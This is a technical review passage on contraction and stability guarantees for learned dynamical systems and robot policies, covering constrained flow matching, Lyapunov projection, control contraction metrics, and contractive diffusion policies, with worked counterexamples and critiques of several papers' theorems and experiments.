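In Push-T, a pusher moves a T-shaped block into a target position and orientation. The policy generates the next eight pusher positions (16 numbers), executes the first, then plans again. The simulator shifted the block up to ten times per episode. The fitted planes had a median of three dimensions, so the network typically controlled three of the 16 directions and the schedule controlled the other 13.

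The researchers trained this policy on straight paths to the demonstrated actions, which need not lie on the selected planes. For a fixed plane, the normal term Qu + αr equals the demonstrated action's offset from the plane divided by 1 − t, so the term becomes very large near the end of generation. The network's tangential error made up only 0.17 of the validation loss of 31.5. The policy is therefore not guaranteed to reproduce the distribution of demonstrated actions, however well it is trained.

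In Robomimic Square, a robot arm places a square nut over a peg. Its actions include 3 × 3 rotation matrices, and here S is the known set of rotations, so the method needs no fitted planes. The researchers tested the new method and ordinary flow matching from the same 50 starting states. Both policies succeeded on 25 and both failed on nine, while 11 succeeded only with the new method and five only with ordinary flow matching. If the two policies were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 5 would occur about 21 percent of the time. On Push-T, the success counts differ by only four episodes, and the 95 percent intervals for the two success rates overlap widely, at about 60 to 84 percent and 69 to 90 percent. The researchers describe only one training run per method. Both results favour the new method but are too small to establish that it succeeds more often.

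The geometric result is much clearer. In Square, the mean distance from a generated matrix to the nearest rotation fell from 0.0451 to 6.4 × 10⁻⁷, and it was lower in all 50 pairs of episodes. However, both policies replaced each generated matrix with the nearest rotation before the arm moved, so the arm always received valid rotations. Any real gain in success must therefore come from the policy's choice of rotations and other commands. Part of that gain could be due to the solver, since the two samplers evaluated their networks equally often but at different times.

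The researchers acknowledge that both success rates are below those of leading generative policies. They attribute this to the disturbances in Push-T and to their deliberately small networks, which have about 156,000 parameters for Push-T and 859,000 for Square. They leave open whether the advantage persists with larger networks. It might shrink, because a larger network could learn the normal motion more accurately by itself.

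### Constraints added after training

*Manifold Attracting Flow Matching* starts from a flow model trained without the constraint and imposes g(x) = 0 only during sampling. Unlike manifold-stable flow matching, it doesn't need to find nearest points.

The constraint applies to the finished sample, while the state halfway through generation is still partly noise. The sampler therefore keeps a candidate a for the finished sample. At each step it does three things:

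1. It uses the network's velocity v to predict the endpoint, x + (1 − t)v.
2. It moves a toward this prediction, using the method's velocity formula from earlier to keep only the tangential motion and make g(a) decay at a chosen rate κ, whatever the network predicts.
3. It sets the network's next input to (1 − t)x₀ + ta, where x₀ is the initial noise.

At t = 1 the input and the candidate coincide, and their shared value is the output. With steps of length h, each step multiplies g(a) by 1 − hκ and adds an error of at most ½Lh²|u|², where u is the velocity of a and L limits how fast the Jacobian of g changes. This added error is zero for linear constraints. The measured errors fit this pattern. The error was about 4 × 10⁻⁸ with a fixed spatial mean, which is a linear constraint, and about 7 × 10⁻⁶ with a fixed kinetic energy, which is quadratic. When the researchers set the energy 20 percent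 above or below its value in the training data, the error exceeded their tolerance until they added a final projection.

If GGᵀ is nearly singular, one can add a small multiple δ of the identity to it before inverting, as a numerical safeguard. Some of the learned normal velocity then remains. In a normal direction where GGᵀ has eigenvalue s, the remaining fraction is δ/(s + δ), which is about 9 percent when s = 0.1 and δ = 0.01.

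The researchers also removed parts of the method one at a time. For the Burgers equation, a simple model of fluid flow, they ran an independent simulation from each sample's own initial field and measured how far the sample departed from it:

| Version | Constraint error | Departure from simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.97% |
| Without the pull toward the constraint | 0.27 | 1.29% |
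| Without movement toward the predicted endpoint | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.70% |

A test with the Poisson equation separates the two kinds of error even more clearly. Each sample is a pair of fields linked by the equation, and the constraint fixes one field at 64 points. The full method violated the equation by 1.70 percent. Removing the movement toward the predicted endpoint raised the violation to 29.0 percent, and removing a gradient term that carries information from the measured points to the rest of the sample raised it to 38.0 percent. The constraint error was 1.72 × 10⁻⁷ in all three versions. As in the distance bound above, the learned part of the velocity does not affect the constraint error, but it determines almost everything else about the sample.

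### Changing the field only where necessary

Both methods discard the learned normal velocity even when it is useful. If the network moves the state toward S at speed 10e from a distance e, manifold-stable flow matching replaces that speed with αe. Lyapunov projection, by contrast, changes the learned field only where it fails a test.

Manek and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Stable Deep Dynamics Models*, use it to make trajectories converge to a single point. They train a vector field f̂ together with a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. The test is ∇Vᵀf̂ ≤ −αV, with a constant α > 0, which makes V decay at least as fast as exp(−αt). Where f̂ fails, they subtract the smallest velocity that makes it pass:

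f = f̂ − ∇V · max(0, ∇Vᵀf̂ + αV)/|∇V|².

By construction, the gradient of V vanishes only at the target, so the inequality holds for any network weights, even before training. The inequality does not imply that neighbouring trajectories steadily approach each other. The earlier two-dimensional example satisfies it unchanged, with V = |x|² and α = 2, even though some neighbouring trajectories separate on the way to the origin.

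Manek and Kolter's theorem states that the target is a globally exponentially stable equilibrium. Boetius, Abdelnaby and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Robot Motions on Manifolds*, found that it need not be an equilibrium. For example, suppose that in one dimension the target is 0, with f̂(x) = 0.5 − x, V = x² and α = 1. For x > 0, the test requires a velocity of −x/2 or lower, so the projection changes the velocity to −x/2 for 0 < x < 1. For x < 0, the learned velocity already passes. At x = 0, both V and its derivative are zero, so the test reduces to 0 ≤ 0 and any velocity passes. The learned velocity of 0.5 therefore remains, and a solver that lands on the target moves off it, to 0.05 with a step of 0.1. The velocity also jumps from 0.5 at the target to almost zero just to the right.

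Boetius and colleagues report that some training runs abort because of this jump, while in others the equilibrium appears to shift during training. The problem can go unnoticed if the network happens to learn a velocity near zero at the target. They found the same flaw in two later methods that build on Manek and Kolter's. They fix it by subtracting the network's output at the target from its output everywhere, which in the example turns 0.5 − x into −x. They then prove exponential stability, including on curved spaces such as the set of orientations, where they must allow a finite number of exceptional starting states because of the topology. In a test on a real robot arm, the corrected method learned from 20 demonstrations to place a book upright on a shelf, and it also worked from starting positions outside the demonstrations.

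Harting, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Locally Stable Neural ODEs and Their Regions of Attraction*, note that the factor ∇V/|∇V|² grows without limit near the target and can make the field change arbitrarily fast there. They too require the learned field to vanish at the target. Their method then replaces the field's whole component along ∇V, as manifold-stable flow matching does with the normal component. The prescribed component makes V fall wherever 0 < V < 1 and stay constant where V = 1, so the states with V < 1 are exactly those that converge to the target. This suits systems that recover only from limited disturbances, which a globally convergent model cannot represent.

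*Learning Dynamics Models with Stable Invariant Sets* (2020) extends Lyapunov projection from points to a set S, such as an orbit or surface. If V is half the squared distance to S, then V and its gradient are both zero on S, so the formula above does not change the learned field there. A method for sets must therefore also make the field tangent to S.

### Attraction in the training target

A designer can also leave the sampler alone and put the attraction into the training data. Jiang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming Flow Policy*, train a network whose flow is the robot's sequence of actions, so that flow time is also execution time. For a demonstration ξ(t), the target velocity at action a is

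ξ̇(t) − k(a − ξ(t)), with k ≥ 0.

The first term follows the demonstration and the second pulls the action back to it. The Jacobian of this field is −kI, so for k > 0 it contracts at rate k in every direction. If the initial actions are Gaussian around ξ(0) with standard deviation σ₀, their standard deviation at time t is σ₀exp(−kt). Jiang and colleagues prove this for the target field. The network only approximates that field, and the sampler does not enforce the pull toward the demonstration.

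If the network's error is at most ε at every state the trajectory visits, the final distance to a single demonstration is at most ε/k, by the earlier disturbance bound. Training doesn't guarantee such an ε, because it draws actions from a Gaussian distribution around the demonstration that narrows as t increases. Late in the motion, the network therefore has few examples of how to return from a larger deviation.

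With several demonstrations, even a perfectly trained network may not contract. Suppose two equally likely demonstrations hold the action at 1 and −1, and that k = 1. At a moment when the standard deviation around each is 0.5, the best network averages the two target velocities, weighting each by how likely its demonstration is at the current action. The result is

−a + tanh(4a),

whose slope at a = 0 is 3. Actions on either side of zero therefore move apart, as they must if the policy is to reproduce both behaviours.

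Despite the lack of a guarantee, the pull improved average scores in every simulated task that Jiang and colleagues tried:

| Task | k = 0 | With the pull |
|---|---|---|
| Push-T, imitating states | 84.0% | 95.1% |
| Push-T, imitating actions | 81.8% | 91.7% |
| Push-T from images | 73.9% | 83.9% |
| Robomimic Lift | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| Robomimic Can | 90.0% | 98.4% |
| Robomimic Square | 53.2% | 78.0% |

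Each score is an average over the five best versions of the network saved during training, with 50 evaluation episodes per task. Choosing these versions by their evaluation scores inflates both columns. Even so, the gain of about 25 points on Square is about twice the 12 points that manifold-stable flow matching gained there. The two experiments used different networks and training procedures, so they don't show which kind of pull is better. The pull in *Streaming Flow Policy* also does more, because it acts in all directions and on the actions the robot executes.

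## When the correction must act through actuators

The designer of a sampler or a simulated model can add any term to its velocity, because the computer produces the whole motion. On a plant ẋ = f(x) + B(x)u, the input u can change ẋ only by combinations of the columns of B(x). A motor can accelerate a joint but cannot change its angle instantly. A quadrotor pushes only along its own vertical axis, so it must tilt before moving sideways.

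### A point mass pushed by a force

Take a unit mass on a line, with position q and force u, so that q̈ = u. The state is (q, q̇) and B = (0, 1)ᵀ. The feedback u = −2q − 3q̇ acts like a spring and a damper, and the closed loop is

q̈ = −2q − 3q̇, with Jacobian J = [[0, 1], [−2, −3]].

The eigenvalues of J are −1 and −2, so the mass comes to rest at 0. But the symmetric part of J has an eigenvalue of about 0.08, so the system fails the Euclidean test. Every other feedback law fails it too, because when two masses have the same velocity at different positions, the Euclidean distance between their states has zero rate of change, whatever the forces.

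The metric M = [[5, 3], [3, 2]] does prove contraction. It gives a gap the squared length

5δq² + 6δqδq̇ + 2δq̇² = (2δq + δq̇)² + (δq + δq̇)².

Under the closed loop, 2q + q̇ decays as exp(−t) and q + q̇ as exp(−2t), so the length shrinks at a rate of at least 1. The eigenvalues of M are about 0.146 and 6.854, which gives an overshoot bound of about 6.9. This bound is conservative, since the smallest constant C that works at rate 1 is √10, about 3.2, and no gap widens by more than about 1 percent.

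A correction designed for velocities may not make trajectories converge when it is applied as a force. If the designer can set a mass's velocity directly, q̇ = −kq brings the mass to 0 at rate k. The same expression used as a force gives q̈ = −kq, an undamped spring that oscillates forever. With damping, as in q̈ = −kq − 3q̇, the mass converges, but raising k above 2.25 does not increase the rate beyond 1.5. At k = 100, a mass released at rest from q = 1 overshoots the target and reaches about −0.62, so a robot whose target is the surface of an object would hit the object.

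The underlying problem is that a force cannot keep the mass at q = 0 if it arrives there with some velocity. In the terms of Manchester and Slotine (2015), in *Control Contraction Metrics*, the set q = 0 is not controlled invariant, meaning that no input keeps every state of the set on it. The line q̇ = −q is controlled invariant, because u = −q̇ keeps the state on it. With s = q + q̇ as the offset from this line, the force

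u = −q̇ − 2s

holds the state on the line and pulls it back when it is off. This force equals −2q − 3q̇, so the spring and damper already were a correction term, with a target set that involves velocity as well as position.

The same construction works for a learned velocity field v(q) with Jacobian J_v. The offset is s = q̇ − v(q), and the force u = J_v q̇ − ks makes it decay at rate k. The position then follows q̇ = v(q) + s, a cascade driven by s, so the whole system contracts if v is contracting and J_v is bounded. However, the controller now needs the Jacobian of the learned field, which can be inaccurate even when the network fits velocities well. An error in J_v causes a force error that grows with speed.

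### Displacements the input cannot influence

For a general plant, a small gap δx between two trajectories and a small difference δu between their inputs obey

δẋ = Aδx + Bδu, with A = ∂f/∂x + Σᵢ uᵢ ∂bᵢ/∂x,

where bᵢ is column i of B. The squared length of the gap then changes at the rate

δxᵀ(Ṁ + AᵀM + MA)δx + 2δxᵀMBδu.

If δxᵀMB is not zero, a suitable δu makes the last term as negative as the designer likes. If it is zero, the input has no effect on the length of the gap, which must already be shrinking. Manchester and Slotine therefore require, for every state, every input and every nonzero δx, that

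δxᵀMB = 0 implies δxᵀ(Ṁ + AᵀM + MA + 2λM)δx < 0.

A matrix M with positive lower and upper bounds that satisfies this condition is a control contraction metric. If such a metric exists and a technical condition described below holds, feedback can make the plant converge at rate λ to any trajectory the plant can follow.

For the free point mass and the metric above, MB = (3, 2)ᵀ, so the force cannot influence displacements proportional to (2, −3), in which the velocity gap is −1.5 times the position gap. These displacements shrink at rate 1.5 without any force, so M qualifies for λ = 1. In the Euclidean metric, the force cannot influence a pure position gap, which does not shrink. For any constant metric [[a, b], [b, c]], the displacements that the force cannot influence shrink at rate b/c, so the metric can work only if b is positive.

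The condition is much stronger than the ability to reach one target. Manchester and Slotine give the example

ẋ₁ = −2x₁ + x₁² − x₂² + u,  ẋ₂ = −6x₂ + 2x₁x₂.

The feedback u = −x₁² − x₂² brings every state to the origin. But a state on the axis x₂ = 0 stays on it under any input, so it cannot reach the plant's equilibria at (3, √3) and (3, −√3). The input acts only on x₁, and near the axis a small difference in x₂ grows at rate 2x₁ − 6 wherever x₁ > 3.

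A further difficulty is that both A and Ṁ can depend on u, which the designer does not yet know. Manchester and Slotine remove this dependence with a second condition, for each column of B:

∂M/∂bᵢ + (∂bᵢ/∂x)ᵀM + M(∂bᵢ/∂x) = 0,

where ∂M/∂bᵢ is the derivative of M in the direction bᵢ. It says that motion along bᵢ leaves the metric length of every gap unchanged, so a large input cannot stretch gaps. If the inputs act directly on the last m states, with B = (0, I)ᵀ, then M must not depend on those states. For a robot whose motors set all its accelerations, M may vary with position but not with velocity.

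The theorem originally relied on the first condition alone, which is insufficient. Manchester and Chaffey (2017), in *An Amendment to "Control Contraction Metrics"*, give the counterexample ẋ = −x + x²u. With M = 1, x = 0 is the only point where the input cannot influence a gap. The gap shrinks there at rate 1, so the condition holds for any λ < 1. But u = 1 keeps a state at x = 1 forever, and no input can move a state from x = 0 to x = 1. Manchester and Chaffey prove the theorem for plants whose matrix B has full column rank everywhere. The theorem also holds if M meets the second condition and the plant without input meets the first.

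If the aim is only to reach a set S, displacements along S need not shrink. Manchester and Slotine therefore add the tangent directions of S to the columns of B, as if extra actuators could push along S. If a metric satisfies both conditions for this enlarged plant and S is controlled invariant, the actual actuators can bring every state to S. For the point mass and the line q̇ = −q, the tangent and force directions span the plane, so no displacements are left to test.

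The search for a metric is convex in W = M⁻¹, which makes it practical for small systems. For a plant with three states, Manchester and Slotine found a metric in about 0.4 seconds. Starting from the state (9, 9, 9), the plant diverged after about two seconds under a standard optimal controller designed for the linearized plant, but converged under the controller based on the metric. Mao and colleagues certify contraction for polynomial systems with up to 1,000 modes, but only by exploiting a special structure in the coefficients.

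### From a shortest path to a feedback law

The metric yields a gain matrix K(x) that tells how to correct small gaps, δu = K(x)δx. To correct a large gap, the controller takes the shortest path γ, as measured by M, from the target state x* to the current state x, and adds up the small corrections along it:

u = u* + ∫₀¹ K(γ(s)) γ′(s) ds,

where u* is the input that goes with the target trajectory. Every small piece of the path then shrinks at rate λ, and so does the distance between its ends. As the states move, the controller computes a new shortest path, which is never longer than the old one.

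When M is constant, the shortest path is a straight line and the integral may have a simple form. Another plant from Manchester and Slotine is ẋ₁ = −x₁ − x₁³ + x₂², ẋ₂ = u. The Euclidean metric works here because a gap in x₁ always shrinks at a rate of at least 1. With K = (0, −1 − 2x₂²), which is twice the gain they suggest, the closed loop contracts at a rate of at least 0.5 on the whole plane. Integration gives

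u = u* − (x₂ − x₂*) − ⅔(x₂³ − x₂*³).

When M varies, the controller must solve an optimization problem for the path at every step. Zhao, Lakshmanan and colleagues (2021), in *Tube-Certified Trajectory Tracking for Nonlinear Systems With Robust Control Contraction Metrics*, say this step requires the most computation. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) avoids this optimization by training an explicit policy whose derivative serves as K, so that two evaluations of the network give the input.

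Under the same metric, controllers can meet the required contraction rate with different amounts of force. Suppose the point mass is at rest at q = 1 and should move to 0. With the metric above and λ = 1, the weakest force that shrinks the distance fast enough is −1.67. The spring and damper also meet the required rate at this state, with a force of −2. Manchester and Slotine's general formula, K = −½ρBᵀM with a constant ρ, needs ρ above 10.5 to meet the contraction condition in every direction, so its force here exceeds 15.75 in magnitude.

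### Disturbances, limits and model error

Whether an input can cancel a disturbance depends on where the disturbance enters. Let the mass be a boat, with q its position over the ground and p its velocity through the water:

q̇ = p + w,  ṗ = −2q − 3p + h.

A gust h acts where the engine does, so the engine could cancel it by applying −h if h were known. A current w changes the position directly, and the engine can counter it only by first changing p. If neither disturbance is known, a gust of size at most D leaves the boat within 0.5D of its target, and a current of size at most D leaves it within 1.5D. The general bound from the metric is 6.9D in both cases.

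Lakshmanan, Gahlawat and Hovakimyan (2020), in *Safe Feedback Motion Planning*, handle disturbances like the gust. An adaptive controller estimates h and subtracts it, and a controller based on a contraction metric tracks the plan. The state stays in a tube around the plan, and a designer can narrow the tube by making the estimator faster, as far as the hardware allows. The proof requires known bounds on f, B and h and on their derivatives. If h is a learning error, those bounds are hard to obtain.

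Zhao and colleagues allow disturbances like the current. They choose the metric and the gain together to make the tube as narrow as possible. Under an extra condition on the metric, they prove that this tube is never wider than the one from the older method, which designs the controller without the disturbance and then multiplies by the overshoot and 1/λ. They tested their method in simulation on an aircraft model and a quadrotor. Lo, Qian and Liu (2026), in *Neural Robust Control on Lie Groups Using Contraction Methods*, extend the approach to states that include orientations and also test it in simulation. Because of the topological limit described earlier, no smooth controller can meet a contraction condition at every orientation, so such a guarantee can hold only in a region.

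Disturbances also restrict the choice of metric because they move the state, which changes Ṁ. *Global exponential stability (and contraction of an unforced system) does not imply entrainment to periodic inputs* (2023) proves that if constant disturbances of any size can act in every direction, only a constant M can keep the system contracting. If the disturbances are bounded, M may vary somewhat with the state.

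Control contraction metrics place no limit on the size of u, so the correction may require more than a motor can deliver. In the circle example, a capped velocity correction could bring the state back only from small offsets. When force is capped, speed matters too. If the force on the point mass cannot exceed 1, a mass moving at speed 4 travels a distance of 8 before it stops, so a pull that begins only where the training data end may begin too late. Zhao and colleagues handle these limits during planning by computing a tube for the input as well. If the feedback may add as much as 3 newtons and the motor can deliver 10, the planner may use only 7.

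If the controller relies on learned functions f̂ and B̂, the model error is

(f − f̂) + (B − B̂)u.

The second part grows with the input. If B is off by 10 percent, the force of 2 in the example above causes an error of 0.2, while the force of 15.75 causes an error of about 1.6. A stronger correction reduces the effect of errors in f but increases the effect of errors in B.

Singh, Richards and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Stabilizable Nonlinear Dynamics with Contraction-Based Regularization*, fit f̂ and B̂ under the constraint that the learned plant has a control contraction metric. They enforce this constraint at sampled states, and the certificate applies to the learned plant, not the real one. The constraint made a large difference when data were scarce. With 100 training samples, a simulated planar quadrotor tracked all 120 plans from the constrained model with bounded error, but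 could not track many of the plans from ordinary regression. Even the ordinary regression setting with the lowest error on 2,000 new samples gave several untrackable plans, so prediction accuracy was a poor guide to trackability. On a real quadrotor, with models trained on 150 samples, the ordinary model led to repeated crashes, while the constrained model kept the error bounded, although the quadrotor grazed the floor once.

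### A legged robot trained with a metric

*ContractionPPO* (Zinage, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy for a four-legged robot together with a contraction metric. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that improves a policy by trial and error to earn more reward. The policy receives sensor readings and outputs target joint positions, which a simple feedback controller turns into motor torques 200 times a second. A second network, needed only during training, computes the metric M(x) from the full simulated state, including the body's position and velocity.

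The training loss adds a penalty whenever V = eᵀMe falls more slowly than a chosen rate, where e is the difference between the state and a desired state. The penalty therefore checks only the direction along e at each visited state, while contraction requires displacements in every direction to shrink. Training took about two hours with 4,096 simulated robots in parallel.

The paper's main theorem is meant to turn limits on how fast the two networks vary into a guarantee. It sums upper bounds on the sizes of all the terms in the contraction inequality other than αM, and states that the system contracts if the sum is less than α, the required rate. This condition has a sign error, because the inequality requires those terms plus α to be negative, and the proof has +α until its last step. For ẋ = x with M = 1 and α = 3, the printed bound is 2 − 3 = −1, but the true value is 2 + 3 = 5. With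 the sign corrected, the bound is never negative, so the theorem cannot certify any system.

A second theorem, on disturbances, is sound in outline because it assumes the contraction inequality instead of deriving it. But the paper writes αM where the usual inequality has 2λM, so α is twice the contraction rate λ, and the final distance should be twice the value the paper gives.

The robot's trajectories are guaranteed to converge if the inequality holds throughout the region explored in training and the robot never leaves that region. Zinage and colleagues assume that the robot stays in the region, and their training loss encourages the inequality to hold but doesn't prove that it does. They also assume smooth dynamics, although forces change abruptly when a foot strikes the ground. The policy, as they describe it, observes the joints but not the body's position. On a uniform surface, two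 robots that differ only in where they stand would therefore move identically and stay the same distance apart, so the full state, which includes position, could not contract in any metric.

The experiments are more convincing than the theory. The robot had to hold a handstand on a moving platform. Over 2,500 episodes, the paper's table gives these failure rates:

| Controller | Failure rate |
|---|---|
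| ContractionPPO | 0% |
| RMA, which adapts to conditions online | 20% |
| PPO alone | 99% |
| TumblerNet, another learned controller | 100% |
| ContractionPPO with M fixed at the identity | 100% |

The accompanying text gives 10, 38 and 89 percent for the first three, without explaining the difference. Both sets of figures favour the new method by a wide margin. The point mass example suggests a reason for the last row. In the Euclidean metric, no force can shrink a pure position gap, so the policy cannot always avoid the penalty. In a wind tunnel, the real robot stayed within 0.8 metres of its starting point at wind speeds of up to 9.6 metres per second, although training had included no such wind. These tests measure whether the robot stays up and in place, not whether two trajectories approach each other.

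### A filter for a hydraulic actuator

*Contraction Metric Based Safe Reinforcement Learning Force Control for a Hydraulic Actuator* (Maitan, Toschi and colleagues, 2026) applies the contraction condition while the machine runs. A hydraulic cylinder presses against a stiff spring, and the controller must make the contact force follow a reference. A reinforcement-learning policy adjusts two gains of a conventional controller, K_p for the current force error and K_i for the accumulated error. The policy learns on the real machine, so a bad choice of gains could damage it.

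The filter adds the smallest change Δu to the valve input that satisfies aΔu ≤ b, with

a = 2vᵀMB,  b = −vᵀ(Ṁ + M(A + BK) + (A + BK)ᵀM + 2λM)v.

Here v is the gap δx. The state has eight components, but v contains only the force error and is zero elsewhere. With a single input, the filter does nothing if b ≥ 0. If b < 0 and a ≠ 0, it adds Δu = b/a, which is proportional to the force error, so in effect the filter corrects the proportional gain. If b < 0 and a = 0, no input satisfies the condition, and a control contraction metric excludes this case in advance.

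Maitan and colleagues prove no theorem about the filtered closed loop. Even a perfect filter would enforce the inequality in only one of eight directions. The filter also relies on a learned model of the actuator and a learned metric. They trained the metric on simulated runs to make the contraction expression negative on stable runs and positive on unstable ones. Contraction theory gives no basis for requiring positive values on unstable runs, since one metric can fail to show contraction in a system that another metric shows to be contracting. The optimization as printed has no limit on Δu, although they describe the filter as respecting actuator limits.

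In a test on the machine, they drew K_p at random between −40 and 40 and K_i between −5 and 5. The force became unstable without the filter and remained stable with it. The filter changed the input by an average of only 0.3 percent of its maximum. The share of time steps that violated the condition fell from 74.75 to 37.5 percent. (The paper labels these steps "verified", but the other figures make sense only if they are violations.) An exact filter on an exact model would allow no violations. The filter failed when K_p exceeded 100, which they attribute to sensor noise or to the filter's limited speed of 100 updates a second.

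For training, they therefore restricted the policy to values of K_p between 15 and 90 and of K_i between 5 and 15. A fixed controller at the top of both ranges was stable and needed no filtering, so the restriction itself may account for much of the safety. They report that the filter reduced oscillation during training but give no figures for a run without it. Their tracking results compare controllers, with errors in newtons for a reference force that oscillates with an amplitude of 300 newtons:

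| Controller | 0.5 Hz | 1 Hz | 1.5 Hz | 2 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on the machine | 5.5 | 6.0 | 8.7 | 11.3 |
| Policy trained only in simulation | 5.3 | 6.8 | 10.2 | 13.0 |
| Fixed gains | 3.3 | 6.3 | 9.7 | 13.0 |

Training on the machine produced less error than fixed gains at the three higher frequencies, with a 13 percent reduction at 2 Hz, but the fixed gains were clearly better at 0.5 Hz.

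## Contraction by construction, by training penalty and by verification

Two methods give more assurance than ContractionPPO's training penalty. A designer can choose a network that satisfies the inequality for any weights, or train an ordinary network and then prove that the inequality holds throughout a region.

### Building the field from its Jacobian

Beik-Mohammadi, Hauberg and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Contractive Dynamical Systems*, start with the Jacobian. A network outputs a square matrix N(x), from which they form

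Ĵ(x) = −(N(x)ᵀN(x) + εI), with ε > 0.

NᵀN has no negative eigenvalues, so every eigenvalue of Ĵ is at most −ε. To get a velocity, they integrate Ĵ along the straight line from a reference state x₀:

f(x) = v₀ + ∫₀¹ Ĵ(x₀ + s(x − x₀))(x − x₀) ds,

where v₀ is a learned velocity at x₀. If Ĵ is the Jacobian of f, then f passes the Euclidean contraction test at rate ε everywhere. Beik-Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that the system contracts for all network weights, so that training needs no constraints.

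In more than one dimension, however, Ĵ is usually not the Jacobian of f or of any other function. A Jacobian must satisfy ∂Ĵᵢⱼ/∂xₖ = ∂Ĵᵢₖ/∂xⱼ, because the order of differentiation does not matter, and the construction does not enforce this. For example, take x₀ = 0, v₀ = (2, 0) and

Ĵ(x) = −[[1 + 6x₂², −2x₂], [−2x₂, 1]].

This matrix has the required form with ε = 1/3. The integral gives

ẋ₁ = 2 − x₁ − 2x₁x₂² + x₂²,  ẋ₂ = x₁x₂ − x₂.

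Both (1, 1) and (1, −1) are stable equilibria of this system. Trajectories that start at these two points stay a distance of 2 apart, so the system does not contract in any metric. Small errors in the network's output would not remove these equilibria, so the guarantee for all weights is false as stated.

If v₀ = 0, a weaker guarantee still holds. The formula becomes f(x) = A(x)(x − x₀), where A(x) is an average of Ĵ along the line, and every trajectory converges to x₀ at rate ε. For full contraction, the designer must make Ĵ a true Jacobian.

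Requiring a symmetric, negative definite Jacobian would limit what the network can represent. Jaffe, Davydov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning Neural Contracting Dynamics* that a field with such a Jacobian always follows the steepest descent of some convex function. Its trajectories therefore cannot spiral. The system ẋ₁ = −x₁ + 2x₂, ẋ₂ = −2x₁ − x₂ spirals into the origin, contracting at rate 1, but the constraint would exclude it because its Jacobian is not symmetric.

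### Extended linearization

Jaffe and colleagues build the velocity directly, which also avoids computing an integral at every state. Their model, ELCD (extended linearized contracting dynamics), has a chosen or learned equilibrium x* and the form

f(x) = A(x)(x − x*),  A = −PᵀP + Q − Qᵀ − αI,

where networks output the matrices P(x) and Q(x), and α > 0 is a constant. Let e = x − x*. The velocity (Q − Qᵀ)e is perpendicular to e, so it moves the state around x* without changing the distance. The other terms pull the state inward:

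d/dt ½|e|² = eᵀAe = −|Pe|² − α|e|² ≤ −α|e|².

Every trajectory therefore approaches x* at rate α, even before training. The structure resembles manifold-stable flow matching, with a single point as the target set.

This proves convergence to a point. For contraction, Jaffe and colleagues rely on a converse theorem that supplies a metric on any closed and bounded region containing x*. They describe the result as global contraction, but the bounds on the metric may get worse as the region grows. The system ẋ₁ = −x₁ + x₁x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₁² − x₂ from the first section is an ELCD system with P = 0, α = 1, x* = 0 and

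Q − Qᵀ = [[0, x₁], [−x₁, 0]].

It contracts on every disc around the origin, but no single constant C works on the whole plane. ELCD thus guarantees convergence to x* from every starting point, and contraction on any bounded region, with an overshoot that depends on the region.

In this basic form, the distance to x* always falls, so the model cannot reproduce a motion that moves away from its goal before returning, as the strokes of handwritten letters often do. Jaffe and colleagues add an invertible network φ and learn the ELCD system in the coordinates z = φ(x). For example, if z = (x₁, x₂ + x₁²) and ż = −z, then

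ẋ₁ = −x₁,  ẋ₂ = −x₂ + x₁².

A state that starts at (3, 3) first moves away from the origin. Contraction in z carries over to x because φ only changes how distances between trajectories are measured, but φ adds to the overshoot. If φ can stretch or shrink lengths by up to a factor of 10, the overshoot may be 100 times as large. They recommend training φ and A together, because a φ trained beforehand may produce motions in z that A cannot represent. They report that this method reproduces trajectories more accurately than Beik-Mohammadi and colleagues' model on handwriting, pendulum and Rosenbrock datasets.

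Beik-Mohammadi and colleagues also change coordinates, but to a space with fewer dimensions. They found their model brittle in higher dimensions when data were limited, so they compress each state into a few numbers, learn the dynamics in that smaller space and decode the result. The decoded states form a surface in the original space, and the guarantee can cover only motion on that surface. They acknowledge that a robot starting elsewhere must first move to the surface and that this motion need not contract. A correction term toward the surface would address that initial motion.

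### A penalty on a diffusion policy

Contraction can also be a training goal for a network with no special structure. *Contractive Dynamical Imitation Policies for Efficient Out-of-Sample Recovery* (Abyaneh et al., ICLR 2025) applied contraction theory to motion plans. *Contractive Diffusion Policies* (Abyaneh, Morissette et al., 2026) applies it to the sampler that generates a robot's actions, so contraction there concerns generation time rather than the robot's motion.

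A diffusion policy learns to turn noise into an action. Training mixes a demonstrated action a₀ with Gaussian noise n to give a = ma₀ + σn, where m² + σ² = 1. A network ε(a, s, t) learns to predict n from the mixture a, the robot's situation s and the diffusion time t. At t = 0 the mixture is the clean action, and at t = 1 it is almost pure noise, the reverse of the convention used above for flow matching. The equation that connects the two ends is

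da/dt = b(t)[−a + ε(a, s, t)/σ], with b(t) > 0,

and the sampler solves it backward, from t = 1 to t = 0.

If J is the Jacobian of ε with respect to a, the right side of this equation has the Jacobian b(−I + J/σ). Abyaneh and colleagues state that sampling contracts when the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of J is below σ. They penalize

max(−β, λ̂ − σ),

where λ̂ is an estimate of that eigenvalue and β limits how much contraction the penalty rewards. The total loss is the usual prediction loss plus γ times the penalty.

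Computing every eigenvalue for each action and time step would be slow, so they use power iteration. It starts with a random vector, repeatedly multiplies it by the symmetric part of J and rescales it to length 1. They report that three or four rounds give a stable estimate. However, power iteration finds the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value, which may not be the largest eigenvalue. If the eigenvalues are 1 and −3, the method returns −3 and the penalty misses the 1. Adding a large enough multiple of the identity to the matrix before iterating, then subtracting the same amount from the resulting eigenvalue, would fix this.

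Their main experiments appear to use a penalty that takes less computation, the Frobenius norm of J_sym + βI, where J_sym is the symmetric part of J. This norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and minimizing it pulls every eigenvalue of J_sym toward −β. They set β to 0.1.

### Which way time runs

The contraction proof in the paper's appendix follows two trajectories as t increases from 0, from action to noise. The sampler runs in the opposite direction, so the velocity and its Jacobian change sign, and the Jacobian becomes b(I − J/σ). Sampling therefore contracts when the smallest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of J is above σ. The printed condition has this inequality reversed, and a sampler that meets it spreads neighbouring actions apart.

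A case with only one demonstrated action a* confirms this. The correct noise prediction is (a − ma*)/σ, so J = I/σ. During sampling, the gap between any two trajectories shrinks in proportion to σ until they all reach a*. Contraction is complete, but the sampler fails the printed condition at every step because 1/σ exceeds σ whenever σ < 1.

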